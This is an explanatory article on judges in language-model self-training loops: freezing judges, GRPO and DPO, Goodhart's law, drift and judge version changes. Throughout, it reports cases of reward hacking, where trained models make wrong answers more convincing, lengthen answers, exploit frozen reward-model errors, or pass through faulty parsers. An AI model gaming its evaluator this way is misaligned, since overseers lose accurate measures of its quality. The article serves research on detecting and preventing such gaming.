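# Frozen judges and multi-metric evaluation in self-training loops for language models

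## How self-training loops use a judge

Self-training improves a language model using outputs that the model itself has produced. The model answers a batch of questions, an evaluator scores the answers, and a training algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The cycle then repeats with the changed model. This saves the cost of having people write or grade the training answers, but it makes the results depend on the evaluator. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines a self-improving system as one that helps to produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better".

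The evaluator in a self-training loop may be a program, such as a test suite or a proof checker. Often it is a judge, a model that scores outputs. Some judges are reward models, networks trained to return a number; others are ordinary language models with a grading prompt. Judges make mistakes, and a model trained against one for long enough tends to learn to exploit them. One common safeguard is to freeze the judge, keeping its weights, prompt and settings fixed during training. Another is to score outputs on several metrics, so that exploiting the errors of any single metric is not enough to score well. How much either safeguard helps depends on how the loop uses the scores.

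### One round

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran a loop that is small enough to follow in full. The trained model (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) was a Qwen3 model, and the questions came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. Each round used 128 questions and went like this:

1. The model writes four answers to each question, with enough randomness in the sampling that the answers differ.
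2. The same model, now with a judging prompt, receives the question and one answer and returns a score. A score of 0.5 or more counts as acceptance.
3. For each question, the loop pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one. A question whose four answers all pass, or all fail, yields no pair.
4. The training algorithm makes up to 96 updates that raise the probability of the accepted answers relative to the rejected ones.
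5. The updated model writes the answers for the next round.

The correct answers to the maths problems appear nowhere in these steps. Zhou had them, but kept them for measuring the loop from outside.

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, built a variant with reinforcement learning and a frozen judge that returned only "correct" or "incorrect". They gave the judge only the text inside the answer tags, so that commentary around a solution could not affect the verdict. In one run, the 7-billion-parameter model also wrote its own integration practice problems, so the only human-made parts of the loop were the prompts and the code.

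### From a score to a changed model

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a reinforcement-learning method that grades each answer against its siblings. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one question, the judge gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

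Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If the judge accepts one answer out of four, that answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the other three get about −0.58 each. If all four get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question. A judge that is too generous to every answer by the same amount does no harm here, because the advantages stay the same, but a judge that is too generous to one particular kind of wrong answer does harm.

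Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, works on pairs and needs no reward during training. For a question $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

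where $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model (usually a copy from before training), $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference. The method's inventors had human preferences in mind; in a self-training loop the judge supplies them. The size of the score difference drops out, so in Zhou's loop an answer at 0.51 beats one at 0.49 just as decisively as 0.99 beats 0.01.

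Best-of-n selection generates n answers from the model and keeps the one the judge scores highest, without updating any weights. Zhou used it, with 16 candidates per problem, as a low-compute substitute for training against a judge, because choosing the top-scoring answer also favours answers that the judge mistakenly scores too highly. A loop can then fine-tune the model on the selected answers.

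Prompt optimisation changes the instruction, again without changing the weights. In the loops that Hu and Tang (2026) studied in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a language model receives the current instruction, a task description and four failures, then writes four new versions of the instruction. The best-scoring version replaces the current one if it does better on a fixed set of items.

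### One answer or two, with or without the key

A judge can score a single output or pick the better of two. Reward models mix the two approaches, because they score one output at a time but usually learn from comparisons. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$. Because this probability depends only on the difference between the scores, adding the same amount to all the scores for one question doesn't change the preferences that the model predicts, as Rafailov and colleagues point out.

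An answer that scores 3.2 on one question is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 2.1 on another, and a fixed pass mark may be strict on one question and lax on the next. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the arbitrary amount in each question's scores, but an average reward over many questions on a training dashboard still includes it.

The other choice is whether to give the judge the correct answer. With a reference answer, the judge only has to check whether the model's answer matches it. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this approach for factual questions. GPT-4o receives the question, the known answer and the model's answer, and the reward is 1 if it judges the model's answer correct and 0 otherwise. A weaker judge may still accept long, wrong responses. In mathematics, a simple rule can often make the comparison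 without a judge.

A reference-free judge gets only the question and the output. This lets self-training reach tasks that have no answer key, but it also causes most of the problems. The judge must either work out the answer itself or go by how convincing the output looks, and Zhou argues that judges do the latter unless something forces them to commit to an answer of their own.

### Three jobs for an evaluator

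So far the judge has had one job, which is to give the reward. A judge in that position is the training judge.

Someone or something must also decide whether an update stays. In prompt optimisation this happens at every step, and in weight training it happens whenever the builder picks one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) over another. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, writes the decision out as a formal rule for a prompt-optimisation loop. Let $S$ be the current prompt and $p$ a proposed patch. The loop applies the patch only if it passes a set of mechanical checks and a language-model grader approves it, and afterwards keeps it only if

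$$R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S),$$

where $R$ is the measured pass rate on the training cases and $S \oplus p$ is the patched prompt. The mechanical checks act as a veto: if one fails, the grader's approval counts for nothing.

The remaining job is to audit the loop from outside. An audit evaluator is a judge or test whose results are never used as reward or to select outputs for training. It needs an anchor, a set of items with trusted answers. Zhou's audit compares final answers with the answer key on questions that the loop never trained on. Simonds and colleagues used a formal checker that checks whether an arithmetic expression equals its target number. Hu and Tang set aside 600 items per task because the best of several noisy scores is usually partly luck, which inflates the winner's score on the items used to choose it.

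One judge often serves two of these roles. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), a language model scores answers against a rubric, GRPO trains on the scores, and the same judge's scores on held-out questions support the choice of checkpoint. Held-out questions help detect gains that exist only on the training questions. They are little help if the trained model has learned tricks that raise the judge's scores without improving the answers, because a trick that works on a training question will probably work on a new one. The paper reports that it does not yet have measurements of the judge's agreement with humans or with other judges, so the judge had not been independently audited.

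An evaluator's role depends on how people use it. If a builder audits ten checkpoints and ships the one with the best results, the audit has become an acceptance test, and the builder needs a new audit.

### Proxy, target and drift

The target is what the builder wants, say correct answers. The proxy is what the loop measures, say the judge's acceptance. Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, concerns what happens when people optimise the proxy. His sentence of 1975 was that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control; the popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) sets out four mechanisms behind the law, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished:

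- Regressional: the proxy is the target plus some noise, so choosing the highest scores partly chooses noise.
- Extremal: optimisation reaches unusual outputs, for which the correlation seen among ordinary outputs no longer holds.
- Causal: the proxy tracks a feature that goes along with quality without producing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, a reward model picks up on length, and training then yields longer answers that are no better.
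- Adversarial: the trained model actively manipulates the proxy. The same paper judged the models in its experiments too weak for this and warned against extrapolating its results to stronger ones.

The severity of the regressional case of Goodhart's law depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simple model $M = G + \xi$, where $M$ is the measure, $G$ the goal and $\xi$ the discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, Goodhart's law holds only weakly. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher measure goes with a *lower* goal among the top values of $M$. This suggests that a few very large errors by a judge can matter more than its average accuracy, which is what benchmarks usually report.

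Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Overoptimisation means continuing to train after higher judge scores stop corresponding to higher true quality. Both become more likely with drift, which happens when the trained model's outputs become less like those used to build or test the judge.

The usual gauge of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the reference model:

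$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

It is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as the trained model favours outputs that the reference model rarely produced. Many loops maximise the reward minus $\beta$ times this quantity. Rafailov and colleagues give the reason: the penalty keeps the model near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. The optimum of this trade-off has a simple form,

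$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and it is worth putting numbers in. Take two answers that start out equally likely, and let the judge mistakenly score one of them a single point higher. With $\beta = 1$ the favoured answer ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$ it ends up about 22,000 times as likely.

The KL penalty is optional in current practice. *DeepSeekMath* includes it in the training loss with a coefficient of 0.04, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which takes its rewards from a rule-based verifier, leaves it out. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference model to the current model at the start of each round, so the penalty restrains how far the model moves within a round but doesn't limit the total movement. KL divergence also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones,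 since a model that has learned to solve the problems can be as far from its starting point as one that has learned to bluff.

### Counting a judge's errors

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them correct, and a judge accepts 19 of the correct answers and 52 of the wrong ones. These numbers approximate the starting state of the main experiment in Zhou's paper.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
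|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Wrong answers | 52 | 28 | 80 |
| Total | 71 | 29 | 100 |

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, 52/80 = 0.65. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that it accepts, 19/20 = 0.95. Discrimination is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, 0.95 − 0.65 = 0.30. It is zero for a judge that accepts everything and, on average, for one that decides by coin flip. The judge–truth gap is the share of answers that the judge accepts minus the share that are correct, 0.71 − 0.20 = 0.51.

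Zhou breaks the gap into its sources. With accuracy $a$, false-positive rate FPR, and false-negative rate FNR (the share of correct answers that the judge rejects),

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR} - a\,\mathrm{FNR},$$

which here gives 0.8 × 0.65 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.51. The gap can never exceed $1-a$, so a model that is right 20% of the time leaves room for a gap of up to 0.80, and one that is right 95% of the time leaves almost none. The minus sign matters as well, because the two kinds of error cancel. A judge that accepted 10 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones would show a gap of exactly zero while getting 20 verdicts wrong. That is why the gap needs the false-positive rate and the discrimination beside it.

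The same table gives a rough idea of what a model would learn from such a judge. Suppose each training pair consists of one accepted and one rejected answer, drawn at random from the 100. (A real loop pairs answers to the same question, so its proportions will differ.) In about 26% of pairs, the accepted answer is correct and the rejected one is wrong, so the model learns to prefer correct answers, as the builder wants. In about 71%, both answers are wrong, and the model can learn only which kind of wrong answer the judge accepts.

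### Reward models and evaluation metrics

None of these statistics is specific to training. People who evaluate machine translation or summarisation have spent years building automatic scorers and testing them against human ratings. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics both score the quality of generated text but developed in separate literatures. To check this, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field per year for 2021 to 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts of the works they cite for keywords associated with each field. Less than 10% of all citations were from one field to the other, while almost 40% of citations in reward-model papers were to their own field. Keyword matching is imprecise, but the pattern held across the years.

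The separation has drawbacks. A benchmark for reward models had included a set of hard translation comparisons, and its creators concluded from the results that the field needed more sophisticated mechanisms, but nobody had tried an existing translation metric. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, and it picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o. From Chinese to English it did worse than GPT-4o, at 59% against 77%. In a second test, on whether a summary is attributable to its source article, a dedicated model trained on such data beat prompted language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those two agreed on 89% of the items, whereas human raters had agreed on 73%, which Gehrmann takes as a sign that both models rely on similar features of the text. Newer judges may well do better on these tests.

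Gehrmann argues that reward-model and metric research should share methods and test data but remain separate fields because of Goodhart's law. A measure that a loop optimises stops being a good measure of what the loop has achieved, so a reward model cannot replace a metric.

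## Why the judge is held fixed

In standard training on human feedback, developers fit a reward model to human preferences, freeze it, and train the language model against it. In a self-training loop, the judge is often the model being trained, so it changes every round unless developers keep an old copy as the judge.

People give four reasons for freezing the judge: scores from different rounds stay comparable, a builder can trace a change in the score to the trained model, the model trains towards the same objective throughout, and the judge cannot gradually learn to approve whatever the model already does. The first two benefits follow almost by definition, but the evidence is mixed on whether the last two lead to a better model.

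### Splitting a rise in score

Suppose judge 1 gives model 1's answers an average of 6.0 out of 10. A round of training then updates both the model and the judge, and judge 2 gives model 2's answers an average of 7.5, an apparent gain of 1.5 points. But when judge 1 scores model 2's answers to the same questions, the average is only 6.2. Only 0.2 points of the gain come from the model, and the other 1.3 come from the change of judge.

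Write $S_j(m)$ for the average score that judge $j$ gives model $m$. Then

$$S_2(2) - S_1(1) = \underbrace{[S_1(2) - S_1(1)]}_{\text{model: } 0.2} + \underbrace{[S_2(2) - S_1(2)]}_{\text{judge: } 1.3}.$$

With a frozen judge the second bracket is zero, and apart from sampling noise the whole change comes from the model.

It's worth filling in the remaining combination too, by having judge 2 score model 1's old answers. Say the result is 6.9:

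| | Model 1's answers | Model 2's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Judge 2 | 6.9 | 7.5 |

Judge 2 scores the old answers 0.9 points higher than judge 1 does, and the new ones 1.3 points higher. The extra 0.4 points are for something specific to model 2. It could be a real improvement that judge 1 was too weak to detect, or a habit that model 2 picked up while the judge was being trained to reward it. The builder can't tell which from the scores alone, and so needs a fixed reference to compare them against.

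A judge's scoring can shift when the judge is trained along with the model. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a Llama-3-8B model wrote answers, scored them out of five, and compared pairs of its own judgments so that training could improve its judging as well. The researchers had each version score answers from the original, untrained model. The average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 after two rounds. Since the answers came from the same model each time, the rise was due to the judge.

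The cause was a bias in the comparison step. When the model compared two judgments of the same answer, it picked the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. Training on those choices pushed the scores up further. An equal rise for every answer would have been harmless, but as scores bunched up near the top of the five-point scale, the judge became worse at telling good answers from mediocre ones.

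A builder can avoid misreading such a rise by storing judge 1 and rescoring every later model with it. This doesn't require freezing the training judge, so the builder can keep judge 1 for comparison and still train against a newer one.

A gain that comes from the model also does not show that its answers are better. When Zhou scored wrong answers with a frozen copy of the original judge, the share it accepted rose from 0.65 before training to 0.89 after. Because the judge was fixed, the whole rise came from the model, whose errors had become more convincing.

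### A fixed objective

If the judge changes during training, an answer that earned a high reward in round 2 may earn a low one in round 4, and the model then has to unlearn what it was taught. In *What Is Missing*, Stranges and Yang (2026) compared a fixed judge with a moving one. Their judge writes a short note on what an answer lacks, and the reward is the similarity between the note and the answer, measured by a model that turns texts into vectors. The fixed judge was the original Llama-3-8B model, and the moving judge was the current version of the model being trained. Stranges and Yang hypothesized that the fixed judge would make training more stable, even if it was the weaker judge.

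GPT-4o mini then compared each trained model with the original on 1,000 test prompts. The model trained with the fixed judge won 52.0% of the comparisons, the one trained with the moving judge 51.3%, and one trained on random verdicts 49.9%. None of these differences was statistically significant. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.6 points, so the experiment could not have detected a modest advantage for either judge. The training loss fell almost twice as far with the fixed judge, which is consistent with the hypothesis, but a constant target is easier to fit whether or not it's good.

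### A judge that learns to agree

A simple calculation shows how a judge that moves with the model can end up approving whatever the model does. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats the reward that a model gives its own answer as the log-probability of that answer under the current model. Put that reward into the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, with the current model $\pi_t$ as the reference, and the next model is

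$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the model initially gives two possible answers to a question 60% and 40% of the time. If the judge is updated each round, the ratio between them is squared each time, and the favoured answer rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. If the original model remains the judge, each round multiplies the ratio by 1.5, and the favoured answer rises to 69%, 77% and 84%. Freezing the judge slows the shift but doesn't reverse it, because the original model already gave that answer a higher probability.

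This sharpening is useful if the favoured answer is correct and harmful if it isn't. Real judges read an answer and write an assessment of it, so their scores may not follow the model's own probabilities so closely. The calculation therefore probably overstates how quickly a real loop would converge on the favoured answer.

### The case against freezing

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang et al., 2024) argues against holding the judge fixed, because a frozen reward model cannot improve alongside the language model, and its quality therefore limits what training can achieve. The paper proposes using a single model to answer prompts and judge the answers. Judging is an instruction-following task, so a model that gets better at following instructions might also become a better judge and then supply itself with better training data.

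"Self-Rewarding Language Models" made its first model, M1, by fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers. The grading examples came from a dataset in which people had ranked several answers to the same prompt. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts. M1 wrote four answers to each prompt and graded each answer three times on a scale up to five, and the average of the three grades was the answer's score. The best and worst answers to each prompt formed a pair, and DPO on 3,964 such pairs produced M2. M2 then wrote and graded its own answers, which gave 6,942 pairs for training M3.

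| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that graded its training pairs | none | M1 | M2 |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The same GPT-4 judge decided the win rates throughout, so none of the rise comes from a change of evaluator. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts by hand, without knowing which model had written them, and found the same trend. However, the answers more than doubled in length, and automatic evaluators tend to favour long answers, a problem Yuan and colleagues raised themselves. They also left open whether reward hacking could occur in their loop. Accuracy on grade-school maths, which wasn't a focus of the training, fell slightly.

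The judge improved, but most of the improvement came from human data. A model fine-tuned only to follow instructions agreed with the human rankings 65.1% of the time. Training on the grading examples raised agreement by 13.6 percentage points, and the two rounds of self-training together raised it by another three.

The experiment did not include a comparison with a frozen judge. M1 graded the pairs that trained M2, as it would have if the judge were frozen. Only M3's training used an updated judge, which agreed with people 1.7 points more often than M1 did. Testing whether this update mattered would have required another run in which M1 graded M2's answers. The experiment shows that a co-trained judge can support two rounds of progress on open-ended instructions, but not that a frozen judge would have done worse. The loop also used an outside model, Claude 2, to compare successive checkpoints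 and decide when to stop training.

### What later work found about self-rewarding

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* includes a rerun of the method on Llama-3-8B, with a correction to stop the answers from growing longer. Over four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5%, so progress had nearly stopped by the fourth. The judge did not improve steadily. On pairs of answers from the original model, it agreed with GPT-4 57%, 53%, 56% and 53% of the time, compared with 56% for the untrained model. With only 170 pairs, the test could have missed a gain of a few points.

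Adding explicit training for the judge raised the final win rate to 39.4%. This supports the view that an unimproved judge limits the model's improvement, although the same training also inflated the judge's scores. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and they report that a growing bias towards whichever judgment came first hindered further gains.

In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a self-training baseline with a language-model judge raised a Llama-3 model's length-adjusted win rate from 20.3% to 21.8%, but the rate fell to 16.9% in the third round. The judge may not have been the only cause. The loop also used the same prompts in every round, which the paper suggests as a possible reason for the drop. How a loop builds its preference pairs also seems to matter. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a variant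 that draws the preferred and rejected answers from different generations of the model. It outperformed plain self-rewarding both when the model judged itself and when a fixed external model, AutoJ, was the judge.

A model's judging does not reliably improve as a by-product of its other training. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports on a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters that used the same weights to write moral arguments and judge them. On 6,433 pairs of arguments where the model gave a clear verdict both before and after training, it picked the human favourite about as often after training (82.2%) as before. The loop in *J-Zero* (2026) trains the judge deliberately, and the judge's accuracy on a benchmark for reward models rose from 92.6% to 94.0%.

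There is also evidence that a frozen judge does not always set a low ceiling. Simonds and colleagues kept their judge fixed, and their self-judged model leveled off at 43% on a university integration contest, which they suspected was because of the judge. But in another run they used GPT-4o as the frozen judge for a model that was already better than GPT-4o at the task. GPT-4o scored 42% on the contest, while the model started at 50%, reached 67%, and was still improving when the researchers stopped because of the cost. A judge can be worse at integration than the model it trains and still be able to check an answer. Where checking is as hard as solving, a weak frozen judge may well be more of a limit.

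Comparisons with frozen external judges have given mixed results. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports a win rate of 24.6% when a 34-billion-parameter reward model chose the pairs in the first round, compared with 27.9% for the self-judging model. The paper suggests that the reward model may have favoured long answers. Another method, SPPO, reached 38.8%, close to Meta-Rewarding's best result, using a different external reward model trained on a large amount of human and GPT-4 data. In both cases the judges differed in more than whether they were frozen, so the results are better evidence about the choice of judge than about freezing. In some later experiments with language models, a co-trained judge did outperform a frozen one.

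### A toy experiment that can be measured exactly

In language-model experiments, nobody can measure the true quality of every possible output. Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, built a setting small enough to make this possible. An output is a sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of eight, which gives $8^4 = 4{,}096$ possible outputs. Each has a fixed true quality that the judge has no access to. The trained model and the judge are both small recurrent networks, and initial training makes the judge partly accurate from the start. Sarr can therefore calculate exact values, instead of estimates from samples, for the model's expected quality and for the judge's alignment, which is the rank correlation between its scores and the true quality.

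When the judge was trained alongside the model, most of the progress came in the first round. The model settled on a few outputs, and by the third round it produced nearly the same one every time. The judge kept training on this shrinking set of outputs and became less accurate. Its scores for the model's outputs still rose, so the training curve looked healthy long after the model had stopped improving.

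Sarr ran the baseline with five random seeds and tried several changes to the loop:

| Condition | Final quality | Judge alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Co-trained judge (baseline) | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Frozen judge | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Judge updated once per ten model updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| Slow updates plus correction on labelled outputs | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| Panel of judges, scores averaged | 1.747 | 0.480 |
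| Judge periodically reset to its starting state | 1.770 | 0.718 |
| Judge continually corrected with the true quality | 2.214 | 0.993 |

The last condition is an upper bound, since a builder with access to the true quality wouldn't need a judge. It shows that the baseline stopped well short of what the model could have learned.

Freezing kept the judge's alignment at 0.718 instead of letting it fall to 0.449, but the model's quality rose by only 0.016, about 3% of the distance between the baseline and the upper bound. Slow updates covered about half of that distance with a slightly less accurate judge. A plausible explanation is that alignment is an average over the whole output space, whereas training concentrates on the outputs with the highest scores. A judge can rank most of the 4,096 outputs sensibly and still be wrong about the few that the model ends up producing, and freezing the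 judge prevents those errors from being corrected.

Sarr attributes the success of slow updates to the extra time they give the model to explore before the judge drifts. That can't be the full explanation, because a frozen judge doesn't drift at all and did worse. If the results hold up, the judge works best when it is updated, but less often than every step.

The sizes of these effects may be somewhat overstated. Sarr tried updating the judge once per 2, 5 and 10 model updates and reported the best setting, and did the same for the panel, the resets and the labelled corrections. The experiments also used only five seeds, and one baseline seed got stuck at a much lower quality than the rest, which lowers the baseline's average. Sarr attributes the panel's gain to avoiding that bad run, and found that the panel did not raise the level at which the other runs stopped.

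More fundamentally, the experiment uses no language, prompts or pretrained model, and its quality function is artificial. A language-model judge has knowledge from pretraining that this judge lacked, and a language model has far too many possible answers to settle on one sequence after three rounds. The experiment shows that a loop can keep its judge accurate and still gain almost nothing from that accuracy, but how often this happens with language models is an open question.

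### A frozen reward model outside language

Freezing looked better in experiments with simulated robots and small grid worlds. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, studied tasks in which the observed reward has a flaw that an agent can exploit. In one task, a robot arm is supposed to reach for a target, but it also earns a 50-point bonus if its tip stays inside a small region for 15 steps. The bonus represents a robot finding a button that gives it reward.

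Their main method tests each new experience before the agent learns from it. It trains two copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without, and discards the experience if the copy that learned from it scores lower under the agent's current estimate of its return. To find out how much this test contributed, the researchers also trained a reward model on early data that contained few or no exploits and froze it. In this simpler baseline, the agent kept learning from everything it did, but with the frozen model's predictions in place of the observed reward.

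Freezing the reward model was essential to this baseline. A live reward model keeps learning to predict the observed reward, which includes the bonus. After the arm had entered the region a few times, a live model would have learned that staying there is worth 50 points and would have rewarded the agent for doing so. The frozen model was trained before the agent found the exploit, so its predictions did not include the bonus, however often the agent went there.

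On five of the seven tasks, the baseline surprised the researchers by doing as well as an agent trained on the true reward. On the three robot tasks, an agent that stopped learning after the initial phase did much worse than one that kept learning, so a fixed reward model left the agent plenty of room to improve.

The frozen reward model failed most clearly in a grid world called Absent Supervisor. The shortest route crosses a cell that carries a penalty, but the observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor was always present in the early data but only half the time afterwards. In nine of ten seeds, the agent with the frozen reward model did worse than the worst agent trained on the true reward. Its observed reward was also low, so Opryshko and colleagues conclude that the reward model was simply inaccurate in the new situation. The baseline fell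 short in one other task, but it could not be compared fairly with the main method there because of a difference in the simulation used for testing.

On one of the five successful tasks, which used a simulated four-legged robot, the agent exploited errors in the frozen reward model in one seed out of ten. The predicted return climbed far above anything the robot could have achieved, while its true performance collapsed. Because only one seed was affected, the drop in average performance was small and not statistically significant, so anyone who looked only at the average would have missed the failure.

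## Fixing the prompt, the parser, the test data and the acceptance rule

A judge with frozen weights can still give different scores to the same output. To score an output, a program puts it into a grading prompt, samples a reply from the judge, extracts a number from the reply and, in some loops, makes a comparison with a stored answer. Changing any of these steps can change the score. Keeping them constant isn't enough either, because the model being trained can still learn to exploit a faulty step.

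### What to fix besides the weights

For each part of the measurement, a builder should store the exact version in use and deny the loop permission to edit it. The trained model should have no way to read the reference answers, and whatever proposes changes should never see the held-out cases. The parts are:

- The judge prompt and rubric. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, paraphrased the grading prompt of a Mistral judge that was giving almost every research proposal the same score. The standard deviation of its scores rose from 0.31 to 0.53. The same paraphrase made no difference to the previous version of the model.
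- The sampling settings, such as the temperature (how random the judge's replies are), the length limit and the number of replies to average. Fixed settings don't make a judge fully repeatable. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, set the temperature to 0, and the judge's rankings still changed when it scored the same outputs again.
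- The output parser and its error handling. Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe a training library that stops with an error when a reward function fails. If it recorded a zero instead, the model would train on a score that had nothing to do with its answer.
- The reference labels and the code that loads them.
- The split between training and held-out cases. Related cases belong on the same side. Lyngkhoi and colleagues keep questions that rely on the same source passage together, so that no held-out question tests a passage from the training set.
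- The rule for keeping an update, including what happens in a tie. In Kim's experiment, between 37.5% and 49.1% of pairs of different outputs got equal scores. On one dataset, picking the earliest of the top-scoring outputs lowered quality by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and picking the latest lowered it by 0.018.

*MAS-Guard* (2026) describes a loop with most of these protections, in which an agent rewrites the prompts of safety filters. A specification file lists what the agent may change, and it can't modify the evaluation code or how the metrics are calculated. The objective is balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, and a filter may raise false alarms on at most 1% of harmless inputs.

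The library of Lyngkhoi and colleagues can draw the judge's prompt at random for each call, so that the trained model cannot adapt to one wording. A builder who wants this can still freeze the set of prompts and the sampling method. Random prompts add noise, because the judge may score two answers to the same question under different prompts.

### When the provider changes the judge

A builder can store the weights of an open-weight judge, but the provider of a hosted judge may put a different model behind the same API name. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, graded student essays with twelve hosted judges, several of which had names that did not guarantee a fixed version. Five comparisons of older and newer models all showed a change in severity, by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. One judge became unavailable partway through the study.

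It's hard to predict whether a new version of a judge will be stricter or more lenient than the last. Zhang and Yang kept the prompt and threshold fixed and compared successive versions of several judges. The newer Qwen judge was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45. The newer Mistral judge gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each.

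Between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed when the judge's version changed, depending on the model family. Some of that was noise, because rerunning a single version also changes the ranking. The version change added 12 percentage points beyond that noise for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. In a loop that trains on the highest-scoring outputs, an unannounced update like this would change the training data as well as the reported scores.

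An anchor set can show whether a change in scores comes from the judge or the outputs. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, had the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items at regular intervals and tracked the gap between its scores and the human labels. The system under evaluation never produces new anchor items, so it cannot affect this gap. A change in the gap therefore means that the judge has changed. If the gap stays the same while scores on new outputs fall, the outputs have changed.

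When Li swapped one Gemini judge for another, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li made the scoring prompt stricter, the method identified the correct cause in 110 of 120 runs. The method used a statistical test that stays valid under continuous checking. An ordinary significance test, repeated after each new result, raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

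Fixed anchors cannot show how well the judge copes with drift in the trained model's outputs.

### Four errors that looked like progress

Wahi's field report shows how faults in the rest of the measurement can mislead an optimiser. It covers several months of work in 2026 on PROCTOR, Wahi's prompt-optimisation system, with nine suites of test cases on contracts and compliance and one on code quality. Wahi catalogues eleven kinds of evaluation failure. In four incidents, the faulty measurement rewarded a useless or harmful change or behaviour.

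The strangest one occurred in an early prototype, where the loop revised a code-quality judge's prompt to bring its ratings, from 1 to 5, closer to reference ratings. One proposed prompt replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge returned prose with no ratings, and the parser failed and silently entered a 3 for every quality. These default ratings lowered the mean absolute error, which is the average distance from the reference ratings, from 0.96 to 0.92. The selection rule therefore promoted the prompt without a rubric, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

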